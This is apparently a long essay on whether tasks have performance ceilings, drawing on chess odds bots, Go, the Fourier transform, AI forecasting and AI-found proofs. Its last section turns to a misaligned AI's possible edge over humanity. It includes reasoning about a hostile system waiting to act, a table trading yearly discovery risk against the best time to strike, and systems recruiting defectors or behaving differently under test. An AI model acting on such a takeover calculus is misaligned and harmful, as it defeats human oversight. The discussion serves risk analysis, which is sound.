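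Nakamura's 12.5% in May 2025 was unusually good. Players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier blitz games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura also lost a match at rook odds, which surprised him because he had expected the rook to make more of a difference. He drew a match at queen odds, played at bullet speed, where each player has only a minute or so for the game.

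Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the results of a challenge from March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half against Leela in 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds. At three minutes per game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still fell short before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, from a starting position that Kaufman says most players would resign.

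Over roughly the same two years, Stockfish's releases added at most 90 points in its own tests of even games, and less on outside rating lists. The odds bots improved much faster, mostly through better training and search, and they still run on graphics cards in Kaufman's home. They also had more room to improve. Top engines rarely make losing mistakes against each other, but people make many, and until 2024 hardly anyone had trained a chess engine to provoke those mistakes.

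Progress has been uneven. In December 2025 the bots still used a year-old network for knight and rook odds because nobody had trained a better one, and recent gains at those odds had come from improvements to the search.

### A rook down in slow games

Critics of the bots often object that people blunder in fast games. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that blitz results prove nothing for this reason and asked for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replied that slow games make it easier to cheat undetected, and that it is hard to persuade titled players to play them for small prizes.

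The best answer to this objection is an event at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025, which Kaufman describes in Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. They mostly used real boards, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Leela played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

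In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so a player rated 2,321 would be expected to score the same against them in even games. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2,220 to 2,460. Most of the opponents were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so 2,321 may be too low.

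Leela did relatively better against stronger opponents, with a performance rating of 2,417 against titled players. Kaufman attributes this to the bot's settings, which are chosen for an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so Leela often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players tend to accept the draw, while stronger ones play on.

Leela usually won by complicating the position and gradually reducing its disadvantage, until one serious error by its opponent made the game close. Lichess's accuracy score compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds scored at least 97%, while some players who lost scored 90% to 92%. The winners' scores may make winning look harder than it is, since a player who has reached an easy endgame can get a high score without much effort.

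Leela also won both games at knight odds, one of them against the event's top-rated player. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three (one because of a computer crash) and lost one.

Kaufman used these results to estimate the rating a person needs to score 50% in slow games. The table's blitz figures are Leela's performance ratings, except for queen odds, where he gives only a rough level.

| Handicap | Slow games | Blitz |
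| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | about 2,600 | above the best humans |
| Rook | about 2,400 | 2,909 |
| Queen for knight | – | about 2,600 |
| Queen | – | close to 2,400 |

Rook odds are closer to knight odds than the traditional values of 5 and 3 suggest. Kaufman thinks those values suit endgames, and for the starting position he proposes 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. The lower rook value fits titotal's trouble with the rook in the corner.

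### How much is thinking time worth?

Extra time helps people a great deal against the odds bots. Between February and late 2025, Leela won 39 rook-odds blitz games against top-50 grandmasters, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters, rated 2,714 on average, scored about 25%. If Kaufman's estimate of 2,400 for Leela's rating at rook odds in slow games is right, the same players would score about 86% with an hour and a half each. They would score about 66% at knight odds, where they have won almost no blitz games.

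Kaufman compares Leela's blitz performance of 2,909 with its 2,321 in Jerusalem and concludes that slow play is worth about 600 points to people at rook odds. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500, so he suggests that odds make time more valuable. But the two results come from very different groups of opponents, and Leela does better against strong ones. Its performance against titled players in Jerusalem was 2,417, which reduces the gap to about 490 points, so the evidence that odds make time more valuable is weak.

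Either figure can be roughly compared with engine results. In a 60-move game, the Jerusalem time control gives each player 120 minutes and 3+2 gives five, a 24-fold difference, or about 4.6 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds between 107 and 128 Elo points to a person's strength. In Schröder's tests, the old engine Fruit gained a similar amount per doubling, but Stockfish 14 gained less than 40.

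The effect is even clearer in the fastest games, with one minute per player and no added time. Playing without its queen, Leela won 338 of these games, drew 50 and lost 58 against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3,000. Kaufman says the best of these players need one second added per move, or two minutes instead of one, to come out ahead. He also thinks knight odds would be about fair for Nakamura at ten minutes plus five seconds per move. Nakamura scored 12.5% at three minutes plus two seconds per move.

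Practice helps people too. Xiong said his many earlier bullet games at queen odds had prepared him for the challenge. One strong amateur lost the first few queen-odds games but eventually scored more than half the points over about 70 games. The bots don't adapt to individual opponents, so a person who keeps playing them can learn their habits.

### Handicaps that are still too large

One Leela bot gives much larger handicaps, up to a queen and two rooks. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen sorted the bot's games by handicap, time control and the human player's rating, then fitted a curve for each handicap to estimate the rating at which a person wins half the time.

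Even a near-beginner can win with enough extra pieces. One reader of Gillen's post had played perhaps 15 normal games in their life and had lost several times at queen odds. When Leela started without its bishops and knights, the reader won on about the ninth attempt, after 40 minutes. Leela had only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns, and after a few exchanges it had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. The reader expected to lose if Leela were missing a queen and a rook instead, because it would have two more pieces to cause trouble with. By Lc0's piece values, the two handicaps are almost equal, at 13 and 13.6 points.

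Lc0's rule of thumb is that each further point of material lowers the bot's performance by about 70 Elo points. Increasing the handicap from two knights to a queen and two rooks would therefore lower it by about 850 points. The rule is only approximate, and Kaufman's estimates for slow games imply a steeper drop, with rook odds 200 points below knight odds rather than the roughly 110 implied by Lc0's rule.

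For any opponent who knows how to play, some handicap decides the game. It may be a rook for a strong master with plenty of time, and four pieces for a near-beginner. Better play has raised these thresholds, but it can't raise them indefinitely, because a side with only a king cannot give checkmate. Even at smaller handicaps, the bot still depends on its opponent's mistakes.

Gillen suspects the online results make the bot look stronger than it is, perhaps by a couple of hundred points. People who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, and some may resign early because the games are unrated. One user who played more than a thousand games produced a spike in one of the charts. The sample from Jerusalem avoids most of these problems, but it is much smaller.

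The bots could still improve, however. Gillen suggests giving them more computing power, or training them on a particular opponent's past games. They currently rely on an average picture of how people play.

### Stones in Go

The best human Go players still gave programs handicap stones in 2012. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo in a three-game match. That is too few games to establish the fair handicap, but two stones is small compared with the nine a professional might give an amateur.

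KataGo's training prepares it only a little for handicap games. In some of its practice games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides take this into account. The side with more search learns to steer towards positions where an opponent with less search makes mistakes. But the same network plays both sides, so it also learns to avoid any trap that works too well. Its training doesn't cover the mistakes that only people make, so it may be worse than a human professional at giving a large handicap to a weak player. A program trained against imitations of human play, as Leela's odds networks were, could probably give professionals more stones than KataGo can.

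## Do real-world tasks have ceilings like those of games?

Some real-world tasks have ceilings much like those of games. Occasionally people can calculate exactly how much room for improvement is left, but usually they can't. They then disagree about how much of the result depends on things nobody can predict, and how many good options even the best people have missed.

### An exact ceiling outside games

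The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Computing it straight from the definition takes about n² operations, because each of the n outputs depends on all n inputs. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n operations. Later researchers reduced this by constant factors, but in about sixty years nobody has found a method whose number of operations grows more slowly with n.

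*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the fewest operations needed to compute a Fourier transform of n values is about n times the square root of log n. The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this problem, in which a program may only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants.

| Method | Growth | Operations for a million points |
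| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct calculation | n² | 10^12 |
| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 2 × 10^7 |
| Best possible | n √(log n) | 4.5 × 10^6 |

These figures use base-2 logarithms and ignore constant factors, so the actual gain at this size could be larger, smaller or zero. On this rough count, Cooley and Tukey's method saved a factor of about 50,000, and no later method can save more than another factor of about 4.5, however intelligent its inventor. For a trillion points, that limit rises only to 6.3.

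So people had come fairly close to the ceiling in 1965, and then missed the remaining improvement for sixty years. The ceiling applies only to exact transforms of arbitrary signals. If only a few frequencies matter, the problem is easier and a program can skip much of the work.

### Chaos and long-range plans

Almost no practical task has a theorem like this, so people who expect low ceilings have to argue from how the world works. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence helps less the further ahead a decision-maker has to plan. In a large system with many people, small initial differences grow until they make any forecast useless.

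If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, halving the initial measurement errors extends useful forecasts by two days, and making those errors a thousand times smaller adds about twenty days. Computing power has a similar effect in chess, where each doubling adds at most a roughly fixed number of rating points. Barak and Edelman expect a harsher limit in many real systems, where they think even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb beyond some horizon. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopelessly unpredictable and to concentrate on those in between, where effort helps most.

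For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. On a scale where the average man scores about 5 and the standard deviation is about 2, doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, and they don't.

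This is weak evidence. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, while voters and company boards look for other things as well. In the same data, chief executives of larger firms scored higher, from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at firms with at least 250. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

A bigger problem for the argument is that a player can win without seeing far ahead. Chess is also unpredictable twenty moves out, and Deep Blue could not predict how its games against Kasparov would end. It chose a good move, waited for the reply and searched again. Chaos makes elaborate plans less valuable, but it does much less harm to a player who keeps making slightly better short-term decisions and revising them.

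Barak and Edelman accept part of this. They expect AI to be far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, and their conclusion depends on people also having AI tools for short-term work. One reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. They would have to do that to be certain, but they present their claims as likely, not proven.

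### Forecasting as a test case

Forecasting allows a more direct test, because forecasters get scores. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are relatively few real tasks in which people are so limited that AI can far surpass them, as it has in chess. In many others, they think most of the remaining error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit. They give forecasting as an example, predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple tools. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

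Irreducible error has an exact meaning under the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has probability p. A forecaster who states q then has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

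The first term is the floor, the lowest score any forecaster can get on average. If p is 0.7, the floor is 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points raises the score by only 0.01. Forecasters near the floor will therefore have similar scores even when their forecasts differ noticeably.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons, where 0 means the two teams did equally well.

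| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the latest season, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could really be about 6 points better. The results can't establish exact parity, but the 20-point gap of 2025 is clearly gone. However, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

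Other comparisons give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters in July. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought it was still worse than the best people on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

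*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. "Already" is too strong for forecasting, because AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't meaningfully passed them. Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are near the limit, but it would also occur if the bots were passing the human level as they continued to improve. Alexander expects another two years of results to settle the question.

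There is less evidence about persuasion. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with it, and compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone. The comparison is not very convincing, because people, unlike dogs, can often follow an argument.

### How much room is left above the best forecasters?

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), also by Alexander, discusses evidence from Daniel Reeves that forecasting is close to its ceiling. In a 2010 study, Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for film revenues. If a crowd betting its own money can hardly improve on a simple formula, perhaps little predictable variation is left.

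Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. Geopolitics is more predictable. Compared with guessing 50% on everything, the markets in the sports study improved the Brier score by 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improve it by 0.13 on their questions. A limit inferred from football would therefore be lower than what people already achieve on other questions.

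To estimate how much better AI could get, Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best team between 40 and 50, and somebody with perfect foresight 100. He makes three guesses about the best achievable score by analogy with earlier advances:

- 56, if the step from the best people to the best AI matches the step from simple models to prediction markets,
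- 65, if it matches the step from professionals to the best human team,
- 85, if the best forecasters are as far from the limit as the best chess players are.

If an event trades at 50% on a good prediction market and then happens, these forecasters would have given it 54%, 56% and 62% on average.

The highest guess assumes that top chess players are about three pawns short of perfect play. That may be too low, at least for fast games, since Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela despite starting a rook ahead, an advantage Kaufman values at four pawns. There is also no reason to expect the gap in forecasting to match the gap in chess. The estimates are mainly useful for showing that AI could be much better than the best people and still be wrong about many things.

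Small improvements in accuracy can be valuable to someone who uses them often. Suppose a bettor knows that events priced at 60% really have a 70% chance. Forecasting 70% instead of 60% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01. But the bettor can maximise long-run growth by staking a quarter of their money each time. If they do this and win 70 of 100 bets, their money grows by a factor of 1.167^70 × 0.75^30, or nearly nine.

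One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Founders whose bots lost money are less likely to tell such stories. This founder also said he couldn't do the same with the larger sum, because his AI had already taken all the easy money. The amount that other people were willing to lose had put a different kind of ceiling on his winnings.

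Some of forecasters' remaining errors look reducible. Alexander says top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A 5% event sometimes happens, so that one miss is weak evidence. But errors that are repeatedly in the same direction aren't random, and a better forecaster could correct for them.

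### Limits outside the task itself

Even where AI could perform a task far better than humans, other factors may limit the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's potential to transform society seriously but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

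Such a limit can be strict. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, even an AI that made discovery instantaneous would only cut the total from ten years to six. Drugs would arrive at most 1.7 times as fast, however much better AI became at discovery.

People can change the length of a clinical trial, unlike the rules of chess. Kapoor and colleagues make this point too. They treat a bottleneck as the starting point for analysis and ask whether regulators could accept faster methods, such as testing by computer simulation. An estimate of the ceiling that takes today's institutions as fixed will be too low if AI helps people redesign them.

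### Do richer domains reward intelligence more?

Ted Sanders, who doubts that transformative AI will arrive soon, used AlphaZero to argue that superhuman intelligence is less alien than people imagine. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no shortcut to winning. Mostly it did what good human players do, but more consistently. Sanders also calculated that AlphaZero without its queen would have a rating of only about 1,500, so a grandmaster would easily beat it.

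The queen estimate now looks much too low, since Leela's odds bots have a blitz rating of close to 2,400 when playing without a queen. Sanders's broader point has held up better, because even those bots lose when the handicap is large enough.

The economist Matt Clancy offered Sanders a different explanation for AlphaZero's familiar style. Chess may have too few good strategies for a radically new idea to exist. If AI found more surprising ideas in Go, which has more possible strategies, that would suggest intelligence becomes more powerful as situations become more open and complex.

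Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, makes a similar argument about what he calls rich domains. A domain is rich for a given reasoner if its options are too numerous and irregular for them to list and check. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich for an adult, who can work through the game and confirm that it holds no surprises. In a rich domain, people can't rule out that a more intelligent opponent will find a winning option they never considered. Most real conflicts are rich, since the participants can do almost anything physics allows.

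The no-limit poker program that planned for only four actions shows that this danger is real. Its designers at least knew which bets they had left out, but in a less clearly defined contest, people might not know which options they had missed.

The number of options is a poor guide to the value of skill, however. Go is deeper than chess on Cauwet and colleagues' count, which fits Clancy's suggestion. But poker is the shallowest game on their list, despite its enormous number of possible decisions. The cards determine the result of most single hands, so a better player needs many hands to show an advantage. Real tasks can likewise offer a huge number of options and still require many attempts before skill makes a clear difference, if luck strongly affects each result.

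*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues from evolution that people are unlikely to be near the limit of performance on any task. In one second, a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers than a person could in a lifetime. People are bad at multiplication because evolution never prepared us for it, not because it is inherently hard. They do much better at chess, which suits human pattern recognition, though they still lose to computers. According to the essay, there is no reason to think that running a research programme suits our brains better than chess does.

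This argument is a good reason not to assume that the human level is special. If the ceiling could be anywhere above the worst possible performance, it would be a strange coincidence for it to lie exactly where the best people are. But the ceiling may still be at or near the human level. Most adults have reached it in tic-tac-toe, and people have come within a small factor of it in computing the Fourier transform.

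### What the 2026 proofs show about mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that there was room above what people had achieved. Mathematicians had been unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct.

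People had strong reasons to look for this proof, and many of the best mathematicians tried and failed to find it. The result resembles the very long wins in endgame tablebases, which always existed but which no person could find. It is much better evidence of room to improve on human performance than a high exam score, because somebody already knows the answers to an exam.

Still, the fact that a problem is unsolved only shows what people have done so far, and nobody knows whether mathematicians would have found a proof by 2050 without AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof therefore shows what a mathematician and an AI system could do together.

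Famous successes also don't show how often the systems fail. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company posted solutions or progress on 372 (about 9%). That is remarkable if the problems were hard and people had failed to solve them, but it doesn't mean the model can solve any problem it is given.

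Publicly available models have also fallen short on problems that people had solved. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right on the First Proof project's test. For the next round, mathematicians submitted unpublished problems for which they already had proofs of at most 12 pages (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Tests like these can show that a model is worse than people, but even a perfect score couldn't show how much better it is, because people have solved every problem on the test.

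Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI. Chance plays no part in whether a proof is valid, and a failed attempt uses up only computing power. Once a system finds a proof, a computer can check it, so one success can make up for any number of failures. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The proofs therefore make it more plausible that AI can far surpass people in fields with reliable checks, such as some kinds of programming. They are much weaker evidence about politics or business, where a failed attempt may be expensive and nobody can rerun the year to see whether another strategy would have worked.

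### The same lead on two scales

Whether a task has a ceiling can also depend on what people choose to measure. Fogelson and colleagues examine this by comparing two developers whose computing power grows at different rates. Let P(C) be performance with computing power C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as C grows. Both developers start with C₀. Each year one multiplies it by b and the other by a smaller factor a, where both are greater than 1. Performance converges if

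P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every choice of a, b and C₀. The theorem is that this always happens if P is bounded, meaning that it can never exceed some fixed value. The proof is short. A quantity that never falls and never passes a fixed value must approach some limit. Both developers' computing power grows without end, so both approach the same limit and the difference between them disappears.

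If P is unbounded, the gap disappears only if P grows more slowly than log log C, again assuming reasonably regular growth. Raising C from 10^20 to 10^40 adds only 0.69 to log log C, using natural logarithms.

Two chess programs can diverge in rating while their win rates converge. Suppose two developers' programs start level with the human champion, and each gains 242 Elo points, the historical average, for every tenfold increase in computing power. If the larger developer's computing power grows tenfold each year and the smaller one's doubles, the larger developer's lead grows by 169 points a year.

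| Year | Larger program's score against the champion | Smaller program's score against the champion | Difference | Larger program's score against the smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.9999 |

Although one program's Elo lead over the other never stops growing, the difference between their scores against the champion grows at first and then shrinks towards zero, because neither can score more than one point per game. Fogelson and colleagues note that bounded measures generally behave this way, so a lead on them is temporary, but it can still be large and last for years.

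The example assumes that the rating line never flattens. In Hex, ratings flattened once the agents played perfectly, even though Hex has no draws and Fogelson and colleagues suggest that strength may be unbounded in games without them. If both programs in the example reached perfect play, their ratings would also converge.

Practical tasks can also have a ceiling on one measure and none on a closely related one. Suppose an AI agent has to complete a chain of steps, each with the same independent chance of an error ε, and that a single error ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

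n = log(0.5) / log(1 − ε)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. An agent that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a 693-step task. On a test of single steps, the second agent scores less than one percentage point higher than the first, and no agent could beat it by more than a tenth of a point. But it can handle tasks ten times as long, and further reductions in the error rate would keep extending that length. The real relationship is probably messier, since agents can notice and repair some of their errors.

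The scale that matters depends on what people want from the system. Either chess program will eventually be good enough for someone who only wants to beat the human champion. But people who need an agent to finish a year-long project will keep paying for a lower error rate long after scores on short tasks have levelled off.

Fogelson and colleagues add that their framework does not cover winner-takes-all contests, where the reward depends on who comes first, not the size of the lead. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the developer with more computing power can keep winning even as the difference in scores approaches zero. When luck affects the result, the chance of winning matters rather than the difference in scores, and a direct contest can be far more lopsided than the competitors' results against a common opponent. By year ten in the chess example, both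 programs beat the champion in nearly every game, but the larger program also beats the smaller one in nearly every game.

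## What bound can be put on a misaligned system's edge?

In the debate over AI risk, the direct contest that matters most is between humanity and a misaligned system. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared it to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. According to titotal, Miles saw no point in working out the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Yudkowsky says in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he can predict that someone will lose to Stockfish, but not exactly how, because he would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves.

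titotal's reply is that an amateur did beat Stockfish, nine times out of ten, when Stockfish started without its queen. If superior skill always won, Stockfish should have won those games too. titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any level of intelligence to overcome. A war against a rogue AI might begin with such a disadvantage, if all the world's militaries faced a system that still needed people to run its servers and supply its electricity.

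Miles and titotal disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), Miles said that a plan to contain or outwit a highly capable AI is "not guaranteed to fail", but is so far from guaranteed to succeed that it doesn't interest him. According to Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles puts the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%, depending heavily on how humanity responds. titotal accepts that we can learn very little from the chess experiment about how large humanity's lead would have to be. Generals have won battles while badly outnumbered, so having 30% more people, the equivalent of an extra queen by traditional piece values, would be nowhere near enough.

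So they mainly disagree about how large a lead is enough, and whether people would still have it when the conflict began.

### Would people still have the extra queen?

The Leela odds bots have since shown that a skilled player can overcome a larger handicap than titotal's games suggested. But the basic point still holds, because even those bots lose if the handicap is large enough.

Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. In an odds game, the players agree on the handicap in advance, and the stronger side has to start with it. A misaligned system could wait for a stronger position before acting. One reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI would not "politely announce itself at its weakest position".

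A misaligned system's position might improve even if it did nothing, because people are giving AI systems more responsibility anyway. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that the danger doesn't depend on superior intelligence. Like a chess player with an extra queen, AI systems with roughly human abilities could have the advantage if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated.

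Resources can also change hands during a conflict, because people, unlike chess pieces, can be persuaded to switch sides. titotal lists defection and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent party. Humanity is also many players rather than one. In the three-player game discussed by Ge and colleagues, two players who coordinate can make the third lose on average, even if the third plays as well as possible. An AI system that recruited some people or other AI systems could put everyone else in a similar position.

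Real conflicts also allow moves that nobody has listed. Miles illustrates this in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021) with DeepMind's Go program. He is sure to lose to it, but he loses only a game. The program can't consider being unplugged, because that isn't a Go move. A system whose domain is the whole world can reason about being switched off as it does about anything else.

Some of those unlisted moves could be new technologies. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Clearer Thinking that a system as far above people as we are above ants could develop technologies we can hardly imagine, and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. His host, Spencer Greenberg, compared this to a fight between guns and swords. That seems right if the gap is so large, but critics like Barak and Edelman doubt that any system would get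 that far ahead of people with their own AI tools.

Games also provide evidence that a resource lead does little for a player who uses it badly. Another reader of titotal's post pointed out that strategy video games often give the computer extra resources at the hardest settings, and that human players reliably beat it anyway.

### What early detection is worth

titotal's scenario requires people to discover the hostile system early, while it still depends on hardware that they control. The reader who raised the problem of timing replied that detecting deceit is itself a battle of brains, which the more intelligent side should expect to win.

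Even unreliable detection can make waiting risky, though. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of success if it acts at once, and this chance rises by ten percentage points for every year it waits. Each year, there is also some chance that people discover the system or replace it with a newer model for unrelated reasons. These invented numbers illustrate how the two effects trade off.

| Yearly chance of discovery or replacement | Best time for the system to act | Overall chance of success |
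| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | after 9 years | 100% |
| 10% | after 8 or 9 years | 39% |
| 20% | after 3 or 4 years | 20% |
| 50% | at once, or after 1 year | 10% |

Even a 20% yearly chance of discovery or replacement would reduce the system's overall chance of success from certainty to one in five. At 50%, the system would gain nothing by waiting.

The example assumes the yearly chance stays the same. It could rise as people develop better tests, or fall as AI systems take over more of the work of running data centres and power grids. The system's dependence on people is an advantage for humanity today, but people could lose that advantage without any conflict.

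### Winning without being perfect

Chess gives a good reason not to take comfort from the simple tasks that AI systems still get wrong. Fortune (2018) reports Kasparov's view that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as an alarm clock, but was good enough to win the match. He said a computer "doesn't have to be perfect, it has to be better", which means making fewer mistakes than its human opponent.

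*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* applies this to AI takeover. Stockfish misjudges fortresses that a beginner can understand, but still beats every human. In the same way, an AI system that outperformed people at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, would probably be capable of taking over the world.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks a single weakness makes a system harmless. But some weaknesses do decide games, because an opponent can steer play into the positions that expose them. Fortresses are rare, and a player losing to Stockfish can seldom reach one. KataGo's blind spot for large rings of stones is much more serious because people who know the attack can use it in most games.

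Wang and colleagues found that weakness by training a program against a fixed copy of KataGo. AI developers can similarly run a system as often as they like before releasing it. How much they learn depends on whether it behaves the same way in tests as after release.

A misaligned system could look for weaknesses too. On Clearer Thinking, Miles said human beings "are not secure systems", and that a safeguard that usually works isn't good enough against an opponent searching for the exceptions.

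### People with AI on their side

Barak and Edelman think it is wrong to picture people competing alone, as the amateur does in Miles's comparison, because people will use every tool they have, including AI. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as writing software that passes certain tests, from AI that pursues its own strategy over years. In their view, a misaligned system with long-term goals would have to overpower future humans assisted by AI with short-term goals. They suggest imagining a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.

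Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were far more useful than short-term AI in several key areas. They doubt that it would be, mainly because the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range plans to work well. titotal similarly suggests that people working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

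If this is right, people's lead in resources would also count for more. Kaufman's estimates for knight odds suggest that an extra piece is worth more to a player who makes fewer mistakes. AI help could therefore improve people's decisions and make their existing advantages harder to overcome.

According to Barak and Edelman, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. The best human players could still compete with engines then. Kasparov recalls playing serious matches against two programs in 2003 and tying both, with one win for each side and several draws. Barak and Edelman say there seem to have been no major tournaments for human-engine teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing.

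Correspondence chess is arguably an exception, since its players still work with engines. But nearly all their games are now draws, so the results can't show whether the human contributes anything.

People with engines were still strong when these tournaments ended, because someone who plays every move Stockfish suggests is as strong as Stockfish. However, that person is no longer checking Stockfish's decisions. This is harmless in chess, where nobody worries that the engine might deliberately suggest losing moves. People who relied on an AI against a misaligned system would need a good reason to trust that AI.

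### A slightly weaker defender

If people have trustworthy AI that is somewhat weaker than the system they face, how much the gap matters depends on whether the contest can end in a draw. When an engine is 50 Elo points behind its opponent, the opponent's expected score is 0.57.

| | Weaker engine loses | Weaker engine avoids defeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 73% of games are draws | 21% | 79% |
| No draws, same rating gap | 57% | 43% |
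| No draws, same ratio of wins to losses | 76% | 24% |

The 73% draw rate comes from Schröder's match between Stockfish and Leela. The last row is probably the fairer comparison, because draws compress ratings. When 73% of games are draws, a 50-point lead means the stronger engine wins more than three games for every one it loses.

In a game that is drawn with perfect play, the weaker engine loses only if it makes a losing mistake, and strong engines seldom do. In a game without draws, one side has to lose, so even a small difference in skill affects the result. That is how AlphaGo Master, though far stronger than any person, could lose most of its games to AlphaGo Zero.

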